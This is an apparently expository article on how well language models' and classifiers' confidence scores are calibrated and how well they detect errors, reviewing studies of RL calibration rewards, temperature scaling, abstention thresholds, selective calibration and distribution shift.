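measured AUROC = 0.5 + (r₁ − r₀) × (true AUROC − 0.5)

where r₁ is the share of truly right answers among those the grader accepted and r₀ is their share among those it rejected. Here r₁ is 1 and r₀ is 0.286, so the measured AUROC is 0.71. Recalibrating on the same grades would remove the apparent overconfidence, but it would fit the scores to the grader's habits and leave the AUROC at 0.71.

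A grader whose mistakes depend on the model's confidence can instead make AUROC look too high. If the grader tends to accept the same false answers that the model gives confidently, it will mark many of the model's most confident errors as correct.

Language-model graders make many mistakes. In *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*, Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026) had gpt-6-sol look for five kinds of false, unsupported or inconsistent content in 9,852 items. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on faulty and on sound items, was between 77% and 83%. When it checked responses against source documents, it missed 5.9% of the faulty ones but wrongly flagged 28.8% of the sound ones. A grader that is given the correct answer should do better, but small differences in AUROC between studies with different graders still mean little.

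### An on-device model with 99% confidence

Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026), in *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, audited the on-device language model that Apple provides to app developers. It has about 3 billion parameters and doesn't expose its token probabilities, so a developer who wants a confidence score has to ask the model for one. The researchers asked this model and three open models of similar size factual questions, and graded all the answers with the same program.

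| Model | ECE of stated confidence | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Apple on-device model | 70.1% | 0.47 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 64.6% | 0.47 |
| Ministral-3B | 57.1% | 0.50 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 54.2% | 0.52 |

The Apple model's average stated confidence was 98.8%. Nearly every answer got about the same number, so the ECE is essentially the gap between that average and the accuracy, which must have been about 29%. Recalibration that preserves the order of the confidence scores could close the gap, but the AUROC would stay at 0.47, so Pandey and colleagues treat AUROC as the more meaningful result.

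The model's stated confidence was a poor guide to its errors, but agreement between its answers was more informative. On free-form trivia questions and school maths problems, stated confidence had AUROCs of 0.529 and 0.519 respectively, while agreement over five samples had AUROCs of 0.749 and 0.789. Abstaining when the samples disagreed raised accuracy among the answered questions from 43% to 83%, but left more questions unanswered and required more computation. A user who sees only one answer can't check for agreement, and the answer's visible features help little. A classifier that used 15 such features, including length and hedging words, separated confident right answers from confident wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.55.

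### Supervised and reinforcement-learned models

Xie and colleagues used normalised token probabilities and the yes-or-no question instead of a stated number, and their results are much better. They tested five open models on seven tasks. Four tasks had fixed labels (yes-or-no reading questions, commonsense questions, news categories and sentence completion), and the other three were school maths, trivia with retrieved documents and trivia without them.

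| Model | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 30B | 85.4% | 0.116 | 0.810 |
| Qwen3 4B | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| GLM-4 9B | 77.3% | 0.111 | 0.792 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 81.7% | 0.159 | 0.786 |
| Gemma-3 4B | 72.1% | 0.256 | 0.749 |

GLM-4 had the best average calibration but only the third-best AUROC. The contrast was sharper on sentence completion, where GLM-4 had an ECE of 0.016 and an AUROC of 0.827, while Qwen3 30B had a far worse ECE of 0.102 but a better AUROC of 0.857.

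They then trained Qwen3 4B further in three ways on the same data. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce example answers. GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method, samples several answers to each question and makes the ones with above-average reward more likely. DPO trains the model on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected.

| Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
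| Original model | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

One theory predicts that supervised training helps calibration, because its loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the data. Reinforcement learning instead keeps raising the probability of whatever earns slightly more reward, until the model is almost certain.

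The results only partly fit the theory. Xie and colleagues write in their abstract that GRPO and DPO "degraded confidence reliability", but both methods lowered ECE relative to the original model, and only DPO lowered the average AUROC. They attribute the lower ECE to higher accuracy, which narrows the gap between an overconfident model's confidence and its accuracy even if its confidence stays the same. That could account for nearly all of GRPO's improvement. DPO's ECE fell by 0.046 while its accuracy rose by only 3 percentage points, so something else probably contributed. The original model had already been trained with GRPO, so the experiment compares ways to continue training after reinforcement learning and can't isolate the harm done by the first round.

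On school maths, DPO improved calibration but worsened error detection. ECE fell from 0.069 to 0.047, while AUROC fell from 0.773 to 0.629.

Supervised fine-tuning improved both calibration and error detection by giving the model direct practice in recognising errors, not by rescaling its old scores. The training data included the question "Is this answer correct?" with labelled replies for the same seven tasks. A later experiment by Wang and colleagues gives reason to doubt that this skill carries over to unfamiliar tasks.

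### A reward for calibrated confidence

Standard reinforcement learning for reasoning models gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lucky guess earns as much as a well-founded answer, and overconfidence costs nothing. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had the model state a confidence q after each answer and changed the reward to

R = correct − (q − correct)²

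where "correct" is 1 or 0. They call the method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. A right answer with a confidence of 0.9 earns 0.99, and a wrong one with the same confidence earns −0.81. At a confidence of 0.5, the rewards are 0.75 and −0.25.

If the answer has a probability p of being right, the expected reward is

p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q²

The expected reward is highest, at p², when the model's stated confidence q equals p, the probability that its answer is right. The model therefore does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating its true probability. A logarithmic penalty in place of the squared one would not always favor the answer most likely to be right. With honest confidence, an answer with a 50% chance of being right would earn 0.5 + ln 0.5, or about −0.19, on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 would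 earn 0.

RLCR's name refers only to calibration, but its squared term is the Brier score, which also rewards discrimination. Even so, much of the reward can come from lowering every score. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time and always states 0.95. Its average penalty is 0.3625. If it always stated 0.60 instead, the penalty would be 0.24. If it then learned to state 0.80 for a half of its answers that is 80% accurate and 0.40 for a half that is 40% accurate, the penalty would fall only to 0.20. In this example, lowering every score reduces the penalty about three times as much as learning to tell the answers apart.

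### Did AUROC improve too?

Language models showed the same gap in the first tests. Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one paragraph. They removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model would often lack the evidence it needed. They also tested the model on six other datasets without further training.

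| Source of confidence | ECE, HotpotQA | AUROC, HotpotQA | ECE, other tasks | AUROC, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, stated | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness reward only, stated | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Correctness reward only, separate classifier | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Correctness reward only, token probability | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| RLCR, stated | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

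RLCR greatly improved both ECE and AUROC over the original model, and its accuracy was about the same as with the ordinary reward. On HotpotQA, however, the answer's average token probability had the best AUROC, which made it the best score in the table for catching errors, even though its ECE was twelve times as high as RLCR's. Damani and colleagues write that this baseline "performs poorly", which is true of its calibration, but an increasing curve fitted on labelled answers could have repaired that. On the other tasks, RLCR was clearly better on both measures.

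Finlay and colleagues trained a model to state two numbers, one after reading the question and another after reasoning and answering. If the model solves a question in six of eight attempts, the target for the first number is 0.75 in all eight, since that number can depend only on the question. The target for the second number is 1 in the six successful attempts and 0 in the other two. The reward combined a squared-error term for each number with the usual reward for a right answer. When they trained everything together from the start, the first number ended up taking only a handful of values, so they trained it alone before adding the rest.

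They compared this method, CALIBER, with simplified versions of earlier methods on a 7B and a 30B model. All training used maths problems. The table gives ECE first and AUROC second. Where there are two stated confidences, it uses the one given after the answer. GPQA is a set of difficult science questions.

| Training | 7B, maths | 7B, GPQA | 30B, maths | 30B, GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before calibration training | 0.208 / 0.644 | 0.419 / 0.584 | 0.137 / 0.609 | 0.248 / 0.626 |
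| Correctness reward only | 0.211 / 0.502 | 0.609 / 0.503 | 0.162 / 0.528 | 0.400 / 0.503 |
| RLCR | 0.092 / 0.753 | 0.149 / 0.601 | 0.029 / 0.807 | 0.130 / 0.618 |
| CoCA-lite (confidence before reasoning) | 0.070 / 0.681 | 0.387 / 0.553 | 0.023 / 0.508 | 0.190 / 0.571 |
| COREA-lite (confidence after, success-rate target) | 0.079 / 0.793 | 0.218 / 0.622 | 0.039 / 0.787 | 0.090 / 0.733 |
| CALIBER | 0.028 / 0.806 | 0.093 / 0.585 | 0.022 / 0.797 | 0.025 / 0.731 |

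On maths, CALIBER improved both ECE and AUROC. Finlay and colleagues chose each method's best checkpoint using the same maths questions they tested on, which slightly inflates the results for all the methods. On GPQA, the 7B model's ECE fell from 0.419 to 0.093 but its AUROC stayed at 0.58, so the training would not have helped someone use the model's confidence to filter its science answers.

On maths, the confidence scores of the 30B model with CoCA-lite performed much like the constant score in the earlier examples. Their ECE was 0.023, almost the best in the column, but their AUROC was near chance at 0.508. The model's accuracy was 82.8%, and a constant confidence of 0.828 would have a Brier score of 0.142, compared with the 0.143 reported.

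Finlay and colleagues also tested the effect of changing only the training targets. They swapped them, training the confidence stated before reasoning on single attempts and the confidence stated after reasoning on the success rate. For the 30B model on GPQA, the swap raised ECE from 0.025 to 0.143 but lowered AUROC only from 0.731 to 0.725, so the original targets greatly improved calibration but barely improved error detection.

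### Why the reward can miss the errors

Wang and colleagues trace the problem to the few high numbers that models state before training. Reinforcement learning can reward only what the model tries. If πᵢ is the probability of stating the confidence value i, uᵢ is the expected reward for doing so, and J is the average over all values, the gradient for that value's logit is

πᵢ(uᵢ − J)

A confidence value that the model states once in a thousand answers is therefore reinforced a hundred times less than one it states once in ten, even if both would earn the same reward. As a result, training mostly moves probability between values that were already common. During RLCR training of Qwen3-8B, ECE fell but AUROC did not rise.

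Their remedy, CalibSFT, is a round of supervised training before the reinforcement learning. They sample 50 answers to each question and set each answer's target confidence to the average of its own correctness (1 or 0) and the success rate on the question. If 30 of the 50 are right, a right answer gets a target of 0.8 and a wrong one 0.3. They then select the training examples so that every confidence value appears equally often.

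The table shows their averages over eight maths benchmarks and eight other benchmarks, in percent. ReDoubt, CoCA, DCPO and C3RL are other methods that use a calibration reward.

| Training | ECE, maths | AUROC, maths | ECE, other | AUROC, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 34.4 | 71.9 | 46.9 | 65.7 |
| RLCR | 14.5 | 82.4 | 31.2 | 69.4 |
| ReDoubt | 16.9 | 81.1 | 24.0 | 69.9 |
| CoCA | 20.0 | 80.7 | 24.1 | 66.8 |
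| DCPO | 12.2 | 78.2 | 32.4 | 68.1 |
| C3RL | 28.1 | 68.4 | 48.0 | 62.2 |
| CalibSFT alone | 14.2 | 79.9 | 25.5 | 61.2 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 8.6 | 86.3 | 18.2 | 71.3 |

On the benchmarks, RLCR raised AUROC on maths by ten points, even though the curve was flat during training. This may be because the benchmark questions differ from the training problems. Four of the five reward methods improved both calibration and error detection on both sets of benchmarks. The exception was C3RL, which improved calibration on maths but made error detection worse. DCPO had the lowest ECE of the five on maths but only the fourth-best AUROC.

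The gap is clearest with CalibSFT alone. On tasks unlike its training data, it almost halved ECE but lowered AUROC from 65.7 to 61.2. The model had become less confident in general without learning which answers on unfamiliar tasks were likely to be wrong. Adding reinforcement learning raised AUROC above 65.7.

ECE can change even when a model's confidence does not. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026), which introduced DCPO, notes that ECE can fall during reinforcement learning just because accuracy rises. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) gives an example from a lightly tuned run on Qwen3-14B with an RLCR-style reward. Stated confidence stayed between 0.91 and 0.93 throughout, while ECE moved between 0.12 and 0.22 and closely matched average confidence minus accuracy in each stretch of training. AUROC moved between 0.66 and 0.75 with no steady trend. Someone comparing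 the start of training (ECE 0.194) with a good stretch in the middle (0.121) could have reported better calibration, even though the model had learned nothing about its confidence.

### One temperature for many kinds of question

Decision models return a probability for each option in a list rather than text. Companies sell them as cheap components for routing messages or checking documents, and customers tend to act directly on the probabilities. The usual fix for miscalibration is temperature scaling.

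A single temperature can improve calibration overall while worsening it for some groups of questions. *Chinese Decision* (2026) tested this method on three models and found lower pooled ECE for each, in one case from 1.07% to 0.28%. But for the 0.8-billion-parameter model, ECE rose from 0.17% to 1.13% on medical questions and from 1.50% to 3.06% on financial ones. The fitted temperature was 1.108, which lowers every confidence. This corrects overconfidence but increases calibration error where the model was already well calibrated or underconfident.

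Fitting a separate temperature for each type of question helps only if calibration differs along the same lines as the types. *Small Heads, Strong Decisions* (2026) uses one temperature per type and notes that this can't correct two data sources of the same type if one is overconfident and the other underconfident. A temperature may also fail on new material. *ufakzeka-karar* (2026) reports that, for a Turkish decision model, a temperature fitted on validation data raised calibration error from 0.027 to 0.045 on customer-support questions, which the model had never trained on.

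These subgroup errors also affect error detection. When accuracy differs between subjects at the same stated confidence, the model has grouping loss, which one shared temperature can't remove. Among the decision models that Liu and colleagues tested as judges, the dataset accounted for 58% of the variation in overconfidence and the model for 15%.

Confidence scores sometimes carry little information about correctness. The best temperature is then a high one, which flattens the scores towards a constant and lowers ECE without making them more informative. *Benchmarking System One decision models against trained classifiers and language models* (2026) reports that ECE on social-science tasks stayed between 0.031 and 0.105 after temperature scaling, and that several of the fitted temperatures reached the highest value allowed.

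### Does routing by confidence require calibration?

In *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, Gondil (2026) argues that calibration does improve trustworthiness. Gondil asked four models to predict whether they would refuse a request and to rate their confidence from 1 to 5, then gave them the same request in a fresh conversation. The 300 requests ranged from harmless to clearly harmful, and each had two paraphrases. A routing system would accept predictions with a confidence of 5 and send the rest to a person.

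The last column below follows from the others.

| Model | ECE | Accuracy, all | Share at confidence 5 | Accuracy at 5 | Accuracy below 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.017 | 95.7% | 85.4% | 98.3% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.048 | 93.0% | 65.2% | 96.4% | 87% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.095 | 88.9% | 87.0% | 89.8% | 83% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.216 | 80.0% | 79.1% | 76.3% | 94% |

Routing worked for the Claude models but failed for Llama, even though Llama had high discrimination. Gondil concludes that routing "requires good calibration".

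But the study measures discrimination with d′, a statistic from signal detection theory:

d′ = z(share of refusals predicted) − z(share of compliances wrongly predicted as refusals)

where z is the inverse of the normal distribution function. It describes how well the yes-or-no predictions separate requests that the model refuses from requests it answers. The 1-to-5 confidence rating doesn't enter the formula. Routing depends on whether that rating separates right predictions from wrong ones, and Llama's rating did so backwards. Its most confident predictions were right 76% of the time and the others 94%. Treated as a two-level score, this has an AUROC of 0.41.

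This case shows that routing fails when the ranking is bad. A strictly increasing recalibration would have made Llama's confidence scores lower and more accurate, but the system would still have relied on the less accurate group. Replacing each confidence level with its measured accuracy would help, but only because it would reverse the ranking. GPT-5.2 has a milder version of the same problem. Gondil recommends recalibrating it before routing, but its highest-confidence group would remain 89.8% accurate under any increasing curve.

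The figures also depend on what counts as a refusal. Gondil counted partial refusals, such as declining a request but offering an alternative. When only full refusals counted, GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 88.9% to 56.8%, below Llama's, which barely changed.

Liu and colleagues found a case where calibration wasn't needed. They built cascades of decision models, in which the first model passes its least confident cases to a second. They set each threshold by the share of cases to pass on, so it didn't matter whether a score of 0.9 meant 90% accuracy. The best cascade for detecting fabricated facts started with gpt-6-luna, which was on average the most overconfident of the five decision models. The cascade still improved on gpt-6-luna alone by 1.9 percentage points.

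### Would a threshold chosen on labelled data solve the problem?

Changing the threshold can do the same job as calibration if the scores rank answers well and only their values are wrong. Xie and colleagues tested a system that looked up documents for a trivia question whenever confidence was below a threshold. Raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of questions looked up from 25% to only 31% with the original Qwen3 4B, but from 2% to 84% after supervised fine-tuning. They credit calibration for the finer control. But about 69% of the original model's scores were above 0.9, so a threshold such as 0.99 or 0.999 could have separated them, provided they were not tied. Some may have been tied, because the method set the probability of "No" to zero whenever it was not among the 20 most likely tokens. The fine-tuned model also gained slightly more accuracy from about the same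 number of look-ups, but its better ranking (an AUROC of 0.908 against 0.829) is a more likely explanation for this than calibration.

The Apple model's stated confidence was nearly the same for right and wrong answers, so no threshold could have made it useful for detecting errors. The ranking of Llama's refusal predictions was backwards. Labelled data would have revealed this, but raising the threshold would not have fixed it.

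Even when confidence separates correct from incorrect outputs well, a threshold based on it can miss its accuracy target. Brom (2026), in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, tested two families of decision models whose confidence had an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.96. When Brom picked the threshold at which accuracy on a labelled sample met the target, accuracy on test data from the same source fell below the target in 147 of 190 evaluations. Some thresholds meet the target on the sample by luck, and this rule tends to select them. A method that required statistical evidence of the accuracy met the target in all 190. But when Brom set the threshold for one model on English requests and applied it to 51 other language versions, accuracy reached the 95% target in only eight.

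## When does calibration matter for decisions?

Calibration matters when a decision depends on the value of a confidence score and nobody has labels to check how often predictions with that score are correct. For example, a system that weighs the risk of an error against the cost of a human check needs to know the probability of an error. Calibration isn't necessary if the system always sends its least confident 20% of cases to a person, because it then only has to rank the cases well.

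### Chow's rule

Suppose a wrong answer costs 1, a right answer costs nothing, and abstaining costs d, a number between 0 and 1. If the prediction has a probability q of being right, answering has an expected cost of 1 − q. The system should therefore answer when 1 − q ≤ d, or

q ≥ 1 − d

Under Chow's rule, if a human check costs a tenth as much as an error, the system should answer without one whenever it has at least a 90% chance of being right.

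For a single fixed cost, the rule depends only on whether the probability exceeds a threshold. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of d = 0.2, where the threshold is 0.8, so probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision. But *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) points out that the rule is optimal only with exact probabilities, which nobody has in practice.

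If a system has only the score s, its best rule is to answer when a(s) ≥ 1 − d, where a(s) is again the actual accuracy at score s. If the score is calibrated, a(s) equals s, so the system can apply Chow's rule directly to the score.

### What a misread score costs

In an example from ICLR Blogposts, a classifier labels two equally sized groups of images. It reports a confidence of 0.9 on the first group and gets 80% right. On the second, it reports 0.7 and gets 20% right.

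A user who wants 80% accuracy and trusts these numbers will accept every prediction, because the average confidence is 0.80, but the actual accuracy is 50%. With labelled data, the user would see that only the first group reaches the target, set the threshold between 0.7 and 0.9, and get 80% accuracy on half of the images.

The same example shows what calibration is worth under Chow's rule. Let abstaining cost 0.4, so that the system answers at a score of 0.6 or more:

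| Scores for the two groups | What the system does | Average cost per image |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.7 (miscalibrated) | answers everything | 0.50 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 (calibrated) | abstains on everything | 0.40 |
| 0.8 and 0.2 (calibrated) | answers the first group only | 0.30 |

The constant score can't distinguish errors from correct predictions, yet it leads to a decision with a lower loss than the miscalibrated score, which ranks the two groups correctly. Once the user knows how often predictions scored 0.9 and 0.7 are correct, the loss from using the miscalibrated score falls to 0.30.

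Misreading scores adds an average loss of at most the average gap between confidence and accuracy, which is the ECE with a separate bin for every score. The system makes the wrong choice only when s and a(s) lie on opposite sides of 1 − d. The extra loss is then the distance from a(s) to 1 − d, which is never more than the distance from a(s) to s. Averaging over all predictions gives the bound. In the example, the ECE is 0.30 and the extra loss is 0.20.

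### Which thresholds need labels?

Choosing a threshold to reach a target coverage requires neither labels nor calibration. To answer 80% of cases, a system can sort the scores of some unlabelled inputs and place the threshold just below the top 80%. Fisch and colleagues prove that with n unlabelled inputs, the chance of falling more than ε below the target coverage is at most exp(−2nε²). With 1,000 inputs, the chance of falling more than five percentage points short is under 1%.

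Choosing a confidence threshold to reach a target accuracy requires either calibrated scores or labels. With labels, the sampling error is inversely proportional to the square root of their number, as in the statistical term of Rabanser and Papernot. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound, it takes about 740 labelled predictions above a given threshold to estimate the accuracy there to within five percentage points with 95% confidence, and about 4,600 to estimate it to within two. These numbers apply to a threshold chosen in advance, not to one picked because it met the target on the same labels, like the thresholds that failed in Brom's tests.

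Calibration also requires labels, both to fit the calibrator and to check the result. Its advantage is that these labels can be collected during development, before the model is used to make decisions in a place where privacy or cost rules out collecting more. According to ICLR Blogposts, a user who has labels from that place can tune the same decision rule on an uncalibrated score.

### Costs that vary between cases

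A tuned threshold is right for only one ratio of losses. If an error has loss e and a check has loss d, the system should answer when its confidence q is at least 1 − d/e.

If a company can check an invoice by hand for €5 and loses the full amount when it pays one wrongly, it should automate a €50 invoice at a probability of 0.90 or more, but a €5,000 invoice only at 0.999 or more. A calibrated score of 0.95 therefore justifies automating only the €50 invoice. If a staff shortage raises the cost of a check to €10, the threshold for the €50 invoice drops to 0.80, which the company can calculate without new labels. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) describes a common framework for classifiers that allows for such changes in cost by writing the cost of abstaining as a function of the input.

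The company could instead keep its labelled invoices and tune a new threshold for each new cost. But a list of the right thresholds for every possible cost contains the same information as a calibration curve.

Average calibration may not be enough here. If large invoices have unusual layouts, the system may be right less often on them than on small invoices with the same score. The scores would then be too high on the invoices where errors cost most, even if the overall ECE was low. The company would need to check calibration separately for large invoices.

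The effect of miscalibration also depends on its direction. In ICLR Blogposts' example, a bank turns away profitable customers if its model overstates the probability of default, and lends too much if the model understates it.

### Estimating accuracy without labels

For a calibrated classifier, the average confidence on a set of unlabelled inputs is an estimate of its accuracy there. The same idea works for any cost that depends on whether the prediction is right:

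estimated cost = average of [s × (cost if right) + (1 − s) × (cost if wrong)]

Confidence scores can give a correct estimate of a model's overall accuracy as long as the average confidence equals the average accuracy, even if the model is overconfident at some scores and underconfident at others. But to estimate accuracy above every possible threshold, the scores have to be calibrated over the whole range.

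When overconfidence on one label cancels underconfidence on another, a classifier's average confidence can match its accuracy, but this match can fail when the mix of cases changes. Suppose a classifier labels 900 scans "healthy" with an average confidence of 96% and an accuracy of 95%, and 100 scans "lesion" with an average confidence of 71% and an accuracy of 80%. Its overall average confidence and accuracy are both 93.5%. At another hospital, half of its predictions are "lesion", and its average confidence and accuracy for each label are unchanged. Average confidence now gives an accuracy estimate of 83.5%, while the true accuracy is 87.5%.

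In *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026) calibrate each class separately. They argue that models trained on unbalanced data tend to be overconfident about common classes and underconfident about rare ones, so applying one adjustment to all classes can widen the difference between them. With temperature scaling, for example, their tool (MOVAL) sets a temperature for each class so that its estimated performance matches its actual performance on labelled validation data, then applies those temperatures to unlabelled data.

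Calibrated probabilities for each class can also be used to estimate other measures, such as sensitivity, the share of diseased patients a model catches. If a model flags 10 of 100 scans with an average disease probability of 0.80, about 8 of the flagged patients should have the disease. If the average probability among the other 90 is 0.02, the model has probably missed about 1.8 cases. Its estimated sensitivity is therefore 8 / 9.8, or 82%. For a rare disease, sensitivity is much more informative than accuracy, which would be high even if the model labeled every patient healthy.

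Li and colleagues tested MOVAL on six tasks with 6,572 test settings. They report that it reduced estimation error by 43% in real-world classification and by over 50% in segmentation, where a model labels every pixel of an image. Averaging several confidence scores gave the most reliable estimates. They focused mainly on changes in how images are acquired, such as a different scanner, so the results provide less evidence about changes in what the images show.

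### Calibration compared with accuracy

A user choosing between two models may find that one is more accurate and the other better calibrated. In one comparison of pretrained image classifiers, researchers calculated the total cost of errors and abstentions for several such pairs on ImageNet and ImageNet-R. They varied the abstention rate and set the cost of an error at 1 to 100 times that of an abstention.

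The more accurate model usually had the lower cost. The larger of two Vision Transformers had an error rate of 11.8% and an ECE of 0.017, compared with 19.4% and 0.010 for the smaller. The larger model had the lower cost at every combination of cost settings and abstention rates. Longer pretraining cut a ResNet's error rate from 23.2% to 17.6% and lowered its cost, although its ECE rose from 0.019 to 0.028. Even when one model had an error rate 0.03 lower and the other had an ECE 0.03 lower, accuracy mattered more at most settings. Calibration mattered more only in a few cases with very high abstention rates.

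This comparison understates what calibration can do because it fixed the abstention rate in advance. At a fixed rate, rescaling the scores doesn't change which cases the system rejects, as long as their order stays the same. The costs therefore reflect accuracy and ranking. The models also differ in ECE, but that difference doesn't itself affect the costs. A user who sets the threshold with Chow's rule can lose money through miscalibration, and the comparison couldn't detect that loss.

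For models this well calibrated, though, the conclusion probably holds for that user too. If one error counts as a loss of 1, the earlier bound implies that misreading the larger transformer's scores would add at most about 0.017 to the loss per image (slightly more if the bins hide some miscalibration). Its higher accuracy reduces the loss by 0.076 per image when both models answer everything. With an ECE of 0.30, as in the example of the two groups, the loss from miscalibration could easily outweigh a gain of a few points in accuracy.

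### When a person reads the score

Sometimes a person sees the score and makes the decision. ICLR Blogposts suggest that people can often reason intuitively about probabilities, and give the example of a weighted coin that lands heads 80% of the time. This assumption about users is plausible, but they support it with no experiment. To test it, a study could randomly assign doctors to see the same predictions with calibrated scores, miscalibrated scores or no scores, then compare the groups' decisions and how many of the model's errors each group caught.

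### Rejecting unreliable probabilities

Ordinary selective classification keeps the predictions most likely to be right, which may not be the ones a doctor needs. Fisch and colleagues give the example of a patient with a 30% risk of developing lung cancer. The prediction "no cancer" will probably be right, but the doctor may change the patient's care because of the 30%. They therefore propose selective calibration, in which the system withholds a probability when it is likely to be misleading. Among the cases it accepts, the scores should be calibrated:

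P(cancer | score = r, accepted) = r for every r

They leave the original model unchanged and train a small second network, the selector, to decide which cases to accept. It sees the model's confidence, usually the predicted class, and several measures of how unusual the input is. The main part of its loss is a sum over pairs of cases:

Σᵢⱼ (yᵢ − rᵢ)² (yⱼ − rⱼ)² · gᵢ gⱼ · k(rᵢ, rⱼ)

Here y is the outcome (1 or 0), r is the model's score, and g is how strongly the selector accepts the case. The factor k is large when two cases have similar scores. Accepting both cases then adds a lot to the loss if both scores were far from the outcomes. A second term in the loss stops the selector from rejecting everything.

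This loss is a stand-in for calibration error, but training on it discourages calibrated uncertainty as well as miscalibration. A calibrated score of 0.5 is always 0.5 away from the outcome, so accepting it still incurs a penalty.

Fisch and colleagues trained the selector on altered versions of the training set to prepare it for unfamiliar data. For photographs, they changed colours and shapes. For lung scans, they varied how much each of 33 hospitals contributed. They tested it on kinds of image corruption it had not seen and on 1,337 scans from another hospital. Averaged over coverage levels, calibration error among the accepted cases was 18% to 25% lower than with simpler ways of choosing cases, such as by confidence.

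On the lung scans, abstaining by confidence rejected a disproportionate number of patients who developed cancer, because the most confident predictions were mostly for patients with almost no risk. The trained selector also rejected some patients who developed cancer, but relatively fewer.

However, a selector can't correct a score. In *Improving Predictor Reliability with Selective Recalibration*, Zollo, Deng and colleagues (2024) train a selector together with a recalibrator, either Platt scaling or temperature scaling. If the selector rejects the inputs that need a very different correction from the rest, a single temperature only has to fit the remaining inputs. Zollo and colleagues construct a theoretical case in which selection and temperature scaling together reduce the calibration error to zero, though neither can do so alone.

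Their preferred loss is

−(1/n) Σᵢ gᵢ [cᵢ log sᵢ + (1 − cᵢ) log(1 − sᵢ)]

where c is 1 if the top prediction is right and 0 otherwise, and s is the recalibrated confidence. They scale this by the share of cases accepted and add a penalty if that share differs from the user's target.

They first tested the method on ImageNet and on images of lymph node tissue, with labelled data from the same source as the test data. At four coverage levels for each, it had a lower calibration error than every stand-alone recalibrator in seven of the eight cases. They then tested it under distribution shift. One dataset, RxRx1, contains microscope images of cells after one of 1,139 genetic treatments, and the other is a corrupted version of CIFAR-100. The last two rows are averages over coverages from 50% to 100%:

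| Method | ECE, cells | Accuracy, cells | ECE, CIFAR-100 | Accuracy, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, no abstention | 0.308 | 27.4% | 0.071 | 43.8% |
| Temperature scaling, no abstention | 0.055 | 27.4% | 0.041 | 43.8% |
| Temperature scaling, abstaining at low confidence | 0.071 | 35.3% | 0.048 | 55.3% |
| Selector and temperature trained together | 0.039 | 21.8% | 0.026 | 50.0% |

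Abstaining at low confidence gave the highest accuracy on both datasets, but made calibration worse than temperature scaling alone. Training the selector and the temperature together gave the best calibration of the four methods. On the cell images, though, the jointly trained selector gave lower accuracy than not abstaining at all, because it tended to reject confident predictions, which were more often right.

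Temperature scaling, which any user can apply in minutes, produced most of the improvement in calibration on the cell images. Fitting the temperature first and then the selector gave a slightly lower ECE on those images (0.036) than training the two together.

### When the data change

Calibrated scores and tuned thresholds both depend on the data used to fit them. Ovadia and colleagues made this a prominent concern in 2019 with *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* According to *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026), they showed that calibration gets worse under distribution shift even where accuracy partly holds up, and Guillory and colleagues found the same weakness in accuracy estimates based on confidence.

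Calibration can fail when the mix of inputs changes, even if each input is as hard as before. *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026) deals with this situation, called covariate shift, in which the relationship between inputs and labels stays the same. In the earlier example, equal numbers of sharp and blurred photographs (90% and 40% accuracy) shared a score of 0.65. If the blurred share rises to 80%, accuracy at that score falls from 65% to 50%. A threshold tuned to the old average fails for the same reason. Only a score that matched the model's chance of being right on each photograph would be safe from this kind of shift.

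In *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy*, Su, Julbe i Juanola and Hu (2026) trained classifiers on broad categories, such as "vehicle", using only some of the subtypes, such as cars and aeroplanes, and then tested them on others, such as ships. This shift is easy to overlook because the correct answer is still "vehicle" and nothing is wrong with the image.

The results below are for a ResNet-50. The ImageNet task had 25 categories, with 383 subtypes in training and 3,872 new ones in the test. Living-17 and Nonliving-26 are smaller tasks drawn from ImageNet. In the iNaturalist task, the model predicted the biological order of a species, and half of the 6,854 species were new. The last two columns give ECE on new subtypes, before and after temperature scaling on familiar ones.

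| Dataset | Accuracy, familiar → new | Confidence, familiar → new | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 25 categories | 91.0% → 60.7% | 93.4% → 82.3% | 21.7% | 17.8% |
| Living-17 | 89.2% → 56.8% | 93.4% → 84.4% | 27.6% | 19.6% |
| Nonliving-26 | 84.0% → 45.3% | 88.1% → 71.8% | 26.5% | 18.7% |
| iNaturalist, 25 orders | 76.2% → 63.6% | 86.6% → 82.9% | 19.3% | 8.3% |

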